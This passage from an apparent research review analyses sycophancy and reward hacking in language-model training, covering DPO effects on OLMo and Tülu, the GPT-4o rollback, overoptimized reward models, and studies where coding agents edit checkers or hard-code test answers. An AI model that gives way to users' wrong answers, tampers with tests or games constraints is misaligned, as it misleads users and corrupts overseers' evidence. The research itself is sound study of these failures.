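Yao and colleagues found different patterns in the two lineages with intermediate checkpoints. In OLMo 2, the tendency to give way to a bare objection grew through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and the final stage. In Tülu 3 it was highest after supervised fine-tuning, and DPO reduced it.

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) give exact rates for Tülu 3 and the newer OLMo 3 in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They used 1,000 MMLU questions that every model in the study answered correctly, so the questions are fairly easy. They averaged the results separately for 11 objections that named no alternative answer and 6 that named a wrong one.

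| Correct answers abandoned | OLMo 3, no alternative | OLMo 3, wrong answer named | Tülu 3, no alternative | Tülu 3, wrong answer named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 12.5% | 97.5% | 11.4% | 71.4% |
| After DPO | 31.6% | 96.7% | 7.0% | 61.2% |
| After reinforcement learning with exact checks | 33.0% | 94.5% | 5.3% | 65.7% |

DPO raised the rate at which OLMo 3 gave way to plain objections by 19 percentage points. Earlier training added at most 12.5 points, since the rate was 12.5% when DPO began. For Tülu 3, supervised fine-tuning accounts for the increase, and DPO reversed part of it. When the user named a wrong answer, both models gave way on most questions even before DPO. Testing only this kind of objection would suggest that preference optimization has no effect on sycophancy or slightly reduces it.

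The difference between the two models comes partly from which models wrote the answers in the preference data. In almost half of OLMo 3's comparisons, Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred answer and the smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. Under plain objections, the large model gives way on 13.6% of questions and the small one on 0.6%. DPO trains a model to resemble the writer of the preferred answers and differ from the writer of the rejected ones, apparently including in how often it gives way. When Blank and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected answers, the trained model gave way on only 0.6% of questions, although its general accuracy also dropped sharply. Across 15 pairs of writers, the logarithm of the ratio between the two writers' rates of giving way explained 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate.

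Imitating only the preferred answers raised the rate to just 21.3%. Six other methods that learn from both preferred and rejected answers raised it at least as much as DPO did. Tülu 3's comparisons came from a larger pool of models, and a GPT-4-type judge chose between their answers. Retraining Tülu 3 on the two Qwen models' answers raised its rate to 27.0%.

The preference data does not appear to favor agreement with the user. According to a language-model judge, 5.9% of the preferred answers and 6.4% of the rejected ones endorse the user's position. When only one answer in a pair endorses a false premise, that answer is preferred 10.6% of the time. Removing the 60,000 most suspicious comparisons, out of about 260,000, did not reduce sycophancy. So the bias toward agreement that Shapira and colleagues describe is sufficient to increase sycophancy but isn't necessary. The result fits the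 reward-error view, but developers could inspect every comparison and still miss the error.

### Opinions compared with facts

All the questions in these two stage-by-stage studies have answer keys, so a program could have detected every abandoned answer. The released models still abandoned answers when users objected. Reinforcement learning with exact checks barely changed how often OLMo 3 or Tülu 3 did so under plain objections. A reward for solving problems correctly doesn't necessarily teach a model to defend the solution when a user objects.

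Shapira and colleagues cite 2025 research by Petrov and co-authors on sycophancy in theorem proving, where a model that accepts a false theorem can produce a confident but invalid proof. A formal proof checker would reject such a proof, but a user reading it in ordinary language has to find the mistake themselves.

For opinions, agreement alone doesn't prove sycophancy, since the user may have given a good reason or the model may have given the same opinion anyway. One way to test for it is to present the model with each side of the same dispute. In a 2025 benchmark by Myra Cheng and co-authors, which Yao and colleagues summarize, language models affirmed whichever side of a moral conflict the user took in 48% of cases. This figure can't be compared directly with the 61% to 100% for named wrong answers, because the models, prompts and definitions of giving way differ.

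The available evidence therefore doesn't show that opinions suffer more. Several models are so close to 100% on factual questions that the rate for opinions could hardly be higher. A proper comparison would use the same objections and the same way of counting changed answers for both kinds of question, and would match the questions by how strongly the model favored its first answer. Without that matching, opinions might appear more vulnerable only because the model favored its first answers less strongly.

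The verifiability view can fairly be defended on the grounds that developers could have checked these answers but hadn't done so in arguments with users. The protection then depends on what developers actually check. The experiments also used small models answering with a single letter in short exchanges. According to Yao and colleagues' summary of a 2025 study by Hong and co-authors, larger models and models trained to reason resist sustained pressure better.

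### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case of sycophancy in a deployed model involved opinions, feelings and personal decisions more than facts. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, over April 24 and 25, 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

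OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Its fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI published no experiment that isolated the new reward's effect.

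The new ratings came from the same people who wrote the prompts, and Shapira and colleagues expect the bias toward agreement to be strongest in that case. Chat had not become harder to verify between versions. If OpenAI's diagnosis is right, changing the mix of rewards was enough to make sycophancy noticeably worse.

OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem. Results generally looked good on its standard evaluations, which covered areas including mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI decided to release the model based on the users' response.

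The user trial was a poor safeguard because such trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that the update had added to the reward. If users tend to reward agreement, training raises the ratings, and the higher ratings then look like an improvement in the trial. After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and let concerns about a model's behavior block a launch even when user trials look good.

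## Mathematics and code scored by a learned reward

OpenAI's evaluations of the sycophantic GPT-4o update looked good on mathematics and coding. Steady scores like these don't help decide between the verifiability view and the reward-error view, because developers mostly score both tasks with exact checks. If a learned reward instead scores a task that a program could have checked, the task should stay fairly stable on the verifiability view but degrade on the reward-error view.

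### A helpfulness reward and programming contests

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model R1, includes a graph of a training run that used a learned reward for helpfulness. The reward rose during the run, while performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, fell.

DeepSeek built this reward model with some care, collecting 66,000 pairs of answers to prompts that didn't require reasoning. An earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, judged each pair four times with the answers in random order. DeepSeek kept only the pairs with a clear difference in score, and made sure that preferred and rejected answers were about equally long across the dataset. In use, the reward model scored only the final summary shown to the user, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning before it.

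The proxy reward rates helpfulness on general questions, while the reference reward counts solved programming problems, so a rise in the first and a fall in the second is weaker evidence of reward hacking than if both measured the same thing. If DeepSeek also used the helpfulness reward on code prompts, the model may have learned to write answers that look helpful but contain faulty programs. If only general prompts received this reward, coding may have declined as a side effect, which would be an alignment tax. DeepSeek calls the result reward hacking, but doesn't report the mix of prompts in the run or a comparison with a run without the helpfulness reward.

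Another experiment in the report makes a side effect more plausible. R1's reasoning sometimes mixed languages, so DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the target language, which a program can count without a learned model. In a test with a 7-billion-parameter model, the reward kept the language consistent and mathematics scores stayed about the same, but coding scores fell slightly. Rewarding one quality can therefore lower coding scores even when a simple rule measures that quality.

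Coding did not decline in the released model. In the last stage of training, DeepSeek used exact checks for mathematics, code and logic, and learned rewards for general prompts. It applied the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps, because it had found that using them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

| Benchmark | Before the last stage | After it |
|---|---|---|
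| Codeforces rating | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 64.6% | 65.9% |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 95.4% | 97.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (chat, length-controlled) | 62.1% | 87.6% |

The figures cover the whole stage, so the first 1,300 steps may account for the better coding scores. The exact checks may also have prevented a decline in the last 400 steps. The table does show that mathematics and code scores can hold steady through a short period of training on learned rewards, as long as exact checks continue alongside it.

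DeepSeek gives two reasons for not using learned rewards on reasoning tasks. It had found them prone to hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning, and retraining them takes a lot of computing power and complicates training. By contrast, it trained R1-Zero, an earlier version that learned only from exact checks, for 10,400 steps. The difficulty of retraining matters for the verifiability view, which assumes that developers will repair a faulty reward if they can detect its errors. DeepSeek could detect the errors but found it easier to avoid the learned reward.

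### Rewards trained to recognize correct solutions

A learned reward trained to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones is a better test than a reward for helpfulness, which was never meant to judge programs. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) built rewards of this kind in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, using GSM8K, their collection of 8,500 school mathematics problems. A language model wrote many solutions to each problem, and a second model, the verifier, picked the one it ranked highest. This improved accuracy significantly, and the method gained more from additional data than fine-tuning did. But accuracy eventually fell as the verifier chose from more solutions.

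This is overoptimization on a task with an answer key. The remaining explanation for the decline is that the verifier overrates a few wrong solutions, and a larger sample is more likely to contain one. The decline can't come from raters' taste for long or agreeable answers, because the verifier learned from solutions labelled correct or incorrect, or from forgetting, because best-of-N selection doesn't change the model's weights.

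Even very rare errors can have this effect. Suppose a language model solves a problem in half of its attempts, and one attempt in 1,000 is a wrong solution that the verifier ranks above every correct one. Otherwise the verifier always picks a correct solution if there is one. Accuracy is 50% with one attempt and about 99% with 10, because at least one of the 10 is almost certainly correct and the misranked solution is unlikely to appear. Accuracy then falls to about 90% with 100 attempts and 37% with 1,000.

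Newer verifiers are more robust to optimization. In *AceMath*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) used a 72-billion-parameter reward model to select among solutions written by a 7-billion-parameter model. Average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 72.6% with 8 samples to 74.4% with 128. By the standard formula, KL rose from 1.2 to 3.9 nats. This result shows that a learned reward for mathematics doesn't have to fail early, but accuracy could still fall with more samples, and reinforcement learning often moves a model much further than 3.9 nats.

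Reward models built for general use did worse. When Liu and colleagues had reward models choose among eight solutions, their own 72-billion-parameter model chose a correct one 69.5% of the time on average. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scored 62.8% and InternLM2-20B scored 61.3%. Taking the most common final answer among the eight, which requires no reward model, gave 65.0%. A lack of mathematical training data isn't an obvious explanation, since mathematics made up half of the data for the Skywork reward models.

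### Two tests from the same dataset

RewardBench includes 447 competition problems from a dataset called MATH, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. Several of these general reward models score the correct solution higher about 95% of the time or more. RewardMATH, which Kim and co-authors published in 2024, uses problems from the same dataset but gives each one correct solution and nine incorrect ones. On this test, the same models get between 20% and 37%.

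Part of the drop comes from the format, since guessing would give 50% on the first test and only 10% on the second. A bound shows how much the format can explain. If a reward model ranks a single incorrect solution above the correct one with probability q, the probability that it does so for at least one of nine is at most 9q, so its accuracy against all nine should be at least 1 − 9q. The third column of the table gives this minimum, calculated from the RewardBench scores that Liu and colleagues list.

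| Reward model | RewardBench, MATH problems | Minimum expected against nine similar solutions | RewardMATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 98.7% | 88.3% | 20.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9% | 71.8% | 22.2% |
| InternLM2-20B | 95.1% | 55.9% | 34.0% |
| InternLM2-7B | 94.9% | 54.1% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B | 96.0% | 63.7% | 68.5% |
| AceMath-72B-RM | 97.1% | 73.8% | 68.9% |

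The four general reward models score 17 to 68 points below the minimum, so the solutions in RewardMATH must be harder for them to rank. The two models trained specifically for mathematics score close to the minimum.

The likely reason is style. In RewardBench, people wrote the correct solutions and GPT-4 wrote the incorrect ones. Human solutions tend to be shorter and less detailed, so a reward model can identify the correct one by its style without checking any mathematics. In RewardMATH, the correct solution is GPT-4's rewrite of the human one, and language models also wrote the nine incorrect ones. This explanation is consistent with the style bias in the RM-Bench results for mathematics.

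The difference matters because, during optimization, a reward model compares solutions from the same language model, and these are similar in style. RewardMATH is closer to this situation than RewardBench is. A developer who relied on the RewardBench score could start training with a reward model that was nearly always right on the test but often wrong about the solutions it scored during training.

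Language models acting as judges also scored much lower on RewardMATH than on the RewardBench problems. GPT-4o dropped from 72.5% to 26.0%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 70.7% to 15.3%. Both models are from 2024, and more capable judges may do considerably better. *Confidence as a Reward* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.83 between the ability to solve MATH problems and accuracy on RewardMATH among eight open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Some of this correlation may reflect general differences between the two families.

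The correlation also shows why an answer key matters. A program with the key can mark answers to problems it could never solve, whereas a learned judge without the key has to work out much of the solution or rely on how the submitted solution looks. Mathematics is therefore much harder for such a judge to verify than the usual rankings of tasks suggest, especially when the problems are hard for it.

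### Consistency and correctness

One shortcut for a learned reward model is to score a solution by its internal consistency. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested this by removing or changing parts of the reward model's input. The main experiments used Skywork-o1-Open-PRM, a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution separately.

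Removing the problem generally changed the scores less than any other edit. Replacing it with a different problem changed them more, as did altering the problem's numbers, especially on GSM8K. Deleting all the steps and keeping only the final answer changed them the most.

Xu and colleagues then had a 1.5-billion-parameter reward model choose among 16 solutions from a 7-billion-parameter model. The table gives the average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks.

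| What the reward model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No selection | 64.4% |
| Problem and whole solution | 66.5% |
| Whole solution without the problem | 66.1% |
| Problem and second half of the solution | 65.5% |

About four-fifths of the improvement remained when the reward model wasn't given the problem. On MATH-500, the selected solutions were slightly better without it, though the difference was only three problems out of 500.

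Xu and colleagues conclude that reward model scores depend more on coherence than on correctness, but the evidence supports a weaker claim. Solutions often repeat the facts of the problem, so the reward model can infer much of the problem when it is removed. All 16 solutions were also attempts at the same problem, and an error in one will often show up as a contradiction between its steps, so checking for consistency is a sensible way to find it. When the problem was included, the scores did depend on it, since they changed if the problem or its numbers were wrong.

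Under stronger optimization, a model could learn to write orderly solutions that start from a slight misreading of the problem and contain no other mistakes. A judge that mostly checks consistency would overrate these solutions, while an answer key would reject any with a wrong final answer. The results above come from selecting among 16 samples (about 1.8 nats), so they don't show how soon training would produce such solutions.

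The way a process reward model combines its step scores may also matter. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) describes two methods. Skywork's models estimate the chance of success at each step, so the last step's score serves as the reward for the whole solution. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B looks for the first error, so the lowest step score serves as the reward. In principle, the first method could give a high reward to a solution with an early mistake if the ending looks convincing. The second could favor solutions with few steps, because each added step is another chance of a low score.

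### Code and mathematics under the same reward models

Mathematics with a known answer and code with good tests are about equally easy to check. If being easy to check protected a task even under a learned reward, the two should hold up about equally well. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) provide a comparison in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. They had four language models write 32 answers to each problem drawn from five benchmarks with exact checks, then measured how often a reward model's top-ranked answer was correct as the number of answers to choose from rose from 1 to 32.

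The clearest declines were in code. On MBPP-Plus, a set of short Python tasks with extensive tests, many of the reward models were overoptimized within 32 samples, or 2.5 nats. Frick and colleagues also report how often each judge picked a correct answer over an incorrect one.

| Judge | Mathematics (MATH) | Code (MBPP-Plus) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 54% |
| Athene-RM-70B | 79% | 68% |
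| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 73% | 44% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 70% | 52% |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 68% | 74% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 65% | 49% |
| NaiveVerbosityModel | 50% | 31% |

These figures indicate where some of the curves must turn down. Suppose that a language model gets a share p of its attempts right, and that the reward model picks the correct answer from a mixed pair with probability a. Choosing between two attempts then changes the expected accuracy by

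p(1 − p)(2a − 1).

If half of the attempts are right, InternLM2-7B-Reward improves mathematics by 11.5 percentage points and makes code 3 points worse. Its accuracy on code pairs is below 50%, so using it to select answers makes code results worse from the second sample onward. With OffsetBias, code gains more than mathematics (12 points against 9). The calculation makes the simplifying assumption that the reward model's accuracy, a, is the same for every problem.

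The last row of the table suggests why performance on code suffers. NaiveVerbosityModel is, as its name implies, a baseline that favors longer answers. It does no better than chance on mathematics, but on code it picks the wrong answer in 69% of pairs. In these samples, answers with wrong programs were usually longer. A reward model with a remaining bias toward length would lose little accuracy on mathematics but often choose a faulty program.

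This pattern may depend partly on the prompts. Some models wrote almost identical programs across the 32 samples, so Frick and colleagues asked for comments explaining each part of the code. The comments made the answers longer and more varied, and may have given the reward models more irrelevant text to react to. Frick and colleagues also left out problems that a model almost always or almost never solved, which makes the remaining answers harder to rank than those in an ordinary training run.

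Averaged over the five benchmarks, every reward model finished below its best score, whichever language model had written the answers. With answers from Claude 3 Haiku, InternLM2-7B-Reward peaked at 56.5% and ended at 46.2%, while Athene-RM-70B fell only from 63.3% to 60.5%. Small drops may be noise, since random variation alone can put a curve's peak above its end, but a 10-point drop is harder to explain that way.

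Frick and colleagues also used nine of the reward models to build preference data for DPO, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on each dataset, and collected 12,190 votes from visitors to Chatbot Arena. A reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories predicted the votes better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that a language model can exploit a weakness in any one domain during training. The votes measure popularity and don't show whether the models' programs still passed their tests.

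### Stability without the exact check

Performance on mathematics and code can degrade under a learned reward even when a program could check the answers. With general reward models, code can get worse after a handful of samples, and even verifiers trained on correctness can eventually select worse solutions. The same task can also do well or badly depending on the reward model, as code does under OffsetBias and InternLM2-7B-Reward. These results favor the reward-error view.

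Verifiability still helps indirectly. To train their reward models, Liu and colleagues collected solutions to about 350,000 problems from 14 language models and labelled them by comparing final answers with reference answers, which takes little effort in mathematics. They also added short solutions and solutions from their own models, to make the reward less dependent on style. The resulting reward model was the one that kept improving results up to 128 samples. Nobody can label stories as correct or incorrect in this way, so a reward for fiction is harder to fix. Verifiability helps only if someone collects and labels the data, and the general reward models' results on code suggest that nobody had done this for code.

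The evidence is weaker for reinforcement learning than for best-of-N selection. DeepSeek's graph comes from a training run, but that run's reward was for helpfulness. The experiments with rewards for correctness mostly use best-of-N, which applies limited optimization pressure and can't change what the language model writes. A direct test would train one model on a learned reward for correctness and another on an exact check, both on the same problems, and compare their true accuracy at equal KL.

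## Mathematics and code scored by exact checks

Performance on mathematics can keep improving for thousands of training steps when the reward is an exact check. Such a check applies its rule exactly, but the rule may not match what the developers want. The mismatch is small for final answers in mathematics and can be very large for whole software projects.

### Final answers and proofs

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps on exact checks alone, and *DeepSeek-R1* reports the model's accuracy on the MATH dataset by difficulty. Accuracy rose from about 55% to 90% on the hardest problems, level 5, and from about 78% to 95% on level 4. On levels 1 to 3 it soon reached 90% to 95% and stayed there while the model improved on harder problems. The model's score on the AIME 2024 competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

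The run was stable even though little held the model close to its starting point. DeepSeek used a KL coefficient of only 0.001, and every 400 steps it replaced the frozen copy from which it measured KL with the latest version of the model, so the penalty limited how fast the model moved but not how far. DeepSeek doesn't report the total KL, so the run can't be compared directly with the overoptimization curves of Gao and co-authors.

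DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with a reward for correct answers and a required format. The model's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. In DeepSeek's test of a reward for language consistency, that consistency gradually deteriorated when the reward was left out. Training against an exact check can therefore leave accuracy intact while a quality the check doesn't measure gets worse.

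DeepSeek left proofs out of the training data because their correctness is hard to determine. R1-Zero's curves are therefore not evidence about proofs, although proofs make up much of mathematics. A program can check a proof written in a formal language, but someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the intended theorem.

### Gains under random rewards

A model's score can rise even when the reward is unsound. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and co-authors gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B random rewards, and its score on MATH-500 still rose by about 21 percentage points. Rewarding wrong answers raised the score by about 24 points, and rewarding correct ones raised it by about 29. Llama and OLMo models mostly didn't improve when rewarded at random or for wrong answers. Shao and co-authors suggest that training strengthened useful habits Qwen already had from pretraining, such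 as reasoning in code.

A random reward contains many errors, but they don't consistently favor one kind of answer, so training doesn't reinforce any particular kind of error. On the reward-error view, training on a random reward should do little damage. Steady or rising mathematics scores are therefore weak evidence that a reward is accurate, at least for models like Qwen2.5-Math.

R1-Zero's improvement is harder to explain this way. Its AIME score rose fivefold, and it scored 88.1% on a 2024 Chinese olympiad held after its base model's training data cutoff. However, DeepSeek published no run with random rewards for comparison.

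### Variety of solutions

R1-Zero's curves show the average accuracy of a single attempt. Another measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct, so it also depends on how varied the attempts are.

Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems in 10% of its attempts, while a trained model always solves six of them and never solves the other four. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 60% of the problems and the base model solves 10% on average. With nine attempts, the base model solves 61% on average, while the trained model still solves 60%. With 64 attempts, the base model solves almost all of them.

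Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) note in *Kevin* that earlier research on mathematics found such a reversal at large k. Their model, Kevin, writes GPU kernels, the small programs that run calculations on graphics processors. They gave each model 16 attempts at each of 100 tasks, with eight rounds of revision per attempt. Training raised the average success rate from 11% to 46%, and the share of tasks with at least one success from 56% to 82%. Kevin, which had learned to revise its work over several rounds, kept producing faster programs with extra attempts, while the benefit levelled off for a model trained on single tries. How much variety a model loses therefore depends on the training method as well as the reward.

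The reversal in mathematics resembles mode collapse in fiction and fits the measurement view's prediction that the loss appears only when researchers compare many solutions to the same problem. However, pass@k is an imperfect measure of variety because a lucky guess counts as a solution when only the final answer is checked, and guesses matter more as k grows. R1-Zero also kept some variety. Taking its most common answer from several attempts raised its AIME score from 77.9% to 86.7%, which would be impossible if every attempt at a problem gave the same answer.

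### Tests that the model can edit

Models that write code often have access to the tests. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses a small environment to study what happens when a model can also change them. The model can edit two files. One contains an arithmetic puzzle, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, and the other contains the program that checks the solution. The proxy reward is 1 if the check passes. The true reward, which training never uses, is 1 if the model has solved the original puzzle. An attempt that earns the proxy reward but not the true one counts as a hack.

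Eight models of 3 to 8 billion parameters went through reinforcement learning in this environment. Six got better at the real puzzle, even though the shortcut was available throughout. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack instead. The 3B model ended up hacking in about 60% of its attempts, always by making the puzzle easier.

Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned the six other models on about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini before applying the same reinforcement learning. o4-mini had occasionally cheated when it couldn't find a solution. The filter kept every solution that passed the check, so 1.2% of the examples, fewer than 200, were hacks. These were enough to push the hacking rates of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B above 96%. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%, and Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero.

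In another experiment with 2,000 examples, the researchers varied the share of hacks between 5% and 20% and tested three smaller models. Larger shares generally made hacking start sooner. Llama-3.2-3B, which had resisted hacking when the share was 1.2%, reached a hacking rate of about 80% at each of the larger shares.

When the hacks were removed from the examples, by contrast, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hardly ever hacked during the same reinforcement learning. It solved about 78% of the puzzles by the end, the best result under any of the countermeasures. Performance held up under an exact check in this 2026 result, as it did in R1-Zero's curves, although the run lasted only several hundred steps.

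The runs with and without the hacked examples used the same model, task and faulty check. The examples determined how likely the model was to try a hack, and therefore whether the fault did any damage. This is strong evidence for the reward-error view's claim about reachability. It also counts against the simple form of the verifiability view, since a program can check the puzzle instantly. The puzzle's verifiability didn't help because the reward came from a check the model could change.

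A prompt that forbade tampering suppressed hacking, but the stricter wording also reduced the share of puzzles solved to zero. Deducting part of the reward for each detected hack worked better and let real performance recover.

The tendency to hack also carried over to HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. Among Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's solutions that passed the visible tests, a language-model judge labelled 3% as hacks before this training and 38% afterwards. The judge agreed fairly well with human annotators. The hacks took a different form on these tasks, which suggests the models had learned something more general than a single trick.

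Khalifa and colleagues point out that mathematics with answer matching has no natural loophole of this kind, because the model can't change the answer key. This is one reason to report results for mathematics and code separately.

### How accepted errors spread

Even when a model can't touch the check, some wrong answers may pass. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyze what training does with them. (RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is the usual name for training with exact checks.) They assume a fixed check that never rejects a correct answer. Let p be the share of answers that the check accepts, and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The average reward is p, and the share of correct answers is p(1 − q). Correctness falls while the reward rises whenever

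p · (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) · (rate of change of p).

For example, if p rises from 60% to 70% while q rises from 10% to 30%, the reward goes up but the share of correct answers drops from 54% to 49%.

It isn't obvious why q should rise at all. Correct answers and accepted errors earn the same reward, so the best solution to the penalized objective multiplies their probabilities by the same factor and leaves q unchanged for any one prompt. Any increase for that prompt must come from the path that training takes. Moya and colleagues identify two influences on that path:

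- Hack bias: accepted errors contribute to each update in proportion to their share of accepted answers, so training pushes harder toward them as they become more common.
- Leakage: a change that favors correct answers over rejected ones may also favor accepted errors over correct answers. Leakage can be negative, in which case it counteracts the bias.

The share q grows exactly when the sum of the two is positive.

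When a prompt has three possible answers (one correct, one wrong but accepted, and one rejected) and training can adjust each answer's score independently, the accepted error becomes more likely relative to the correct answer exactly when it is already the more probable of the two. If the model starts with 60% correct answers and 30% accepted errors, training makes the errors rarer. With those figures reversed, training makes the correct answer rarer even though the reward still rises.

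This may help explain how fewer than 200 hacked examples could have such a large effect. On a puzzle that the model can't solve, only a hack can earn the reward. The same hack works on every puzzle, so a model that learns it on hard puzzles can also use it on those it could have solved. Baronio and colleagues' experience with GPU kernels is consistent with this. A weak 7-billion-parameter model hacked the reward and failed to learn the task. A stronger 32-billion-parameter model improved, with strict rules in place to catch known hacks.

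Moya and colleagues also prove that the prompts, answers and rewards recorded during training can't show whether the check accepted wrong answers, because the record would look the same if every accepted answer were correct. This is a problem for the verifiability view, because when the exact check is itself the reward, developers can't find its errors by comparing answers with it. They need another way to tell which answers are correct.

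The proof assumes that developers have no other knowledge of which answers are correct, but in practice they often have some. In Countdown-Code, for example, comparing the files before and after an attempt is enough to expose a hack. Moya and colleagues propose auditing some of the accepted answers and using the results to correct the training. In their experiments, one of which used a language model, this reduced the number of wrong answers that were accepted and increased the number of correct answers.

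### Single functions

The quality of a test suite depends partly on how much work developers put into it. For contest problems, DeepSeek had one of its earlier models write programs that generate test cases. The company discarded cases that correct submissions failed, then selected cases that exposed incorrect submissions.

Faulty tests seem to make cheating much more common. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) gave three commercial coding agents 154 hard contest problems and most of the tests, which the agents could read and edit. Nine of the problems were ambiguous because the tests accepted only one of several valid outputs or contradicted the problem statement. The table gives the share of problems on which each agent hard-coded answers to particular tests instead of solving the general problem.

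| Problems | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 145 unambiguous | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| 9 ambiguous | 44.4% | 33.3% | 22.2% |

The figures for the ambiguous problems represent only four, three and two cases. Some of these problems were also practically impossible to pass honestly, so the agents had little choice but to cheat or fail. Moya and colleagues exclude this kind of fault, in which a check rejects correct answers, from their analysis. Under such a check, only the shortcut is rewarded.

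*EvilGenie* tested finished models, so it can't show whether training on exact checks caused the cheating. Gabor and colleagues found no significant trend in cheating over time across a wider set of ten models. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, newer ones cheated less, possibly because they needed to cheat less often on a fixed set of problems.

### Whole software projects

No practical set of tests can cover every combination of features in a large program. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured the consequences with 30 projects, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. Coding agents received a specification and visible tests, which mostly checked one feature at a time. Hidden tests then combined the same features, as real use would. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their results on the hidden tests varied widely.

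Zhao and colleagues call the difference between the two pass rates the reward hacking gap. The largest gap was 21 percentage points on projects under 10,000 lines and 100 points on those over 25,000. The 90th percentile of the gap grew by 27 or 28 points for every tenfold increase in project size (the paper gives both figures), although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

Task length may not be the direct cause, because larger projects were also tested much less thoroughly. The last column is calculated from the averages that Zhao and colleagues report.

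| Lines in the reference program | Projects | Average lines | Average visible tests | Lines per visible test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 | 9 | 5,100 | 53 | 96 |
| 10,000 to 25,000 | 13 | 13,800 | 66 | 209 |
| Over 25,000 | 8 | 45,600 | 54 | 844 |

Each visible test thus had to cover almost nine times as much code in the largest projects as in the smallest. Adding visible tests in proportion to project size would show how much of the trend comes from thin coverage.

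The gap also includes ordinary mistakes, because an agent that honestly fixes every bug the visible tests catch will still leave bugs they miss. Khalifa and colleagues explicitly don't count such cases as hacking without evidence that the model exploited the tests. Zhao and colleagues did find deliberate exploits, including a program that stored the answers to known tests, but the size of the gap doesn't show how common they were. The gap is better evidence of overoptimization, since the proxy score was nearly perfect while the reference score was much lower. Further rounds of search and revision didn't reliably close the gap, and the largest gaps often grew. Forgetting can't explain the result, because the agents' weights didn't change.

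Reinforcement learning on whole software projects is harder to judge from the published evidence. DeepSeek used little of it to train R1 because the tests took too long to run, and reported no large improvement over DeepSeek-V3 on software engineering.

How an evaluator counts cheating can largely determine a model's measured ability. In June 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. METR calls none of these figures robust, and they come from an evaluation, not a training run. They do support one part of the measurement view, that a report of steady or rising coding ability may depend heavily on what the evaluator accepts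 as a solution.

### Constraints met to the letter

Developers also use exact checks for parts of open-ended tasks, where a prompt may combine an ordinary request with a constraint that a program can check, such as a word count or a required keyword. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) gives one example in which DeepSeek V4 Pro had to include exactly five numbers in an explanation and returned little besides the numbers. The answer passed the check, but language-model judges rated it 2.00 out of 10, compared with 9.33 for the model's answer to the same request without the constraint.

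Yoon and colleagues tested whether training encourages such answers, using three models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters in five configurations. They compared a reward based only on the constraints with their corrected version, CALIF, which adds a bonus when an acceptable answer is about as probable as the starting model's own answers, given the request without its constraints. Answers more probable than this earn nothing.

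| Average over five configurations | Constraint satisfaction (0–100) | Answer quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.98 | 4.51 |
| Exact check alone | 44.93 | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.64 | 4.59 |

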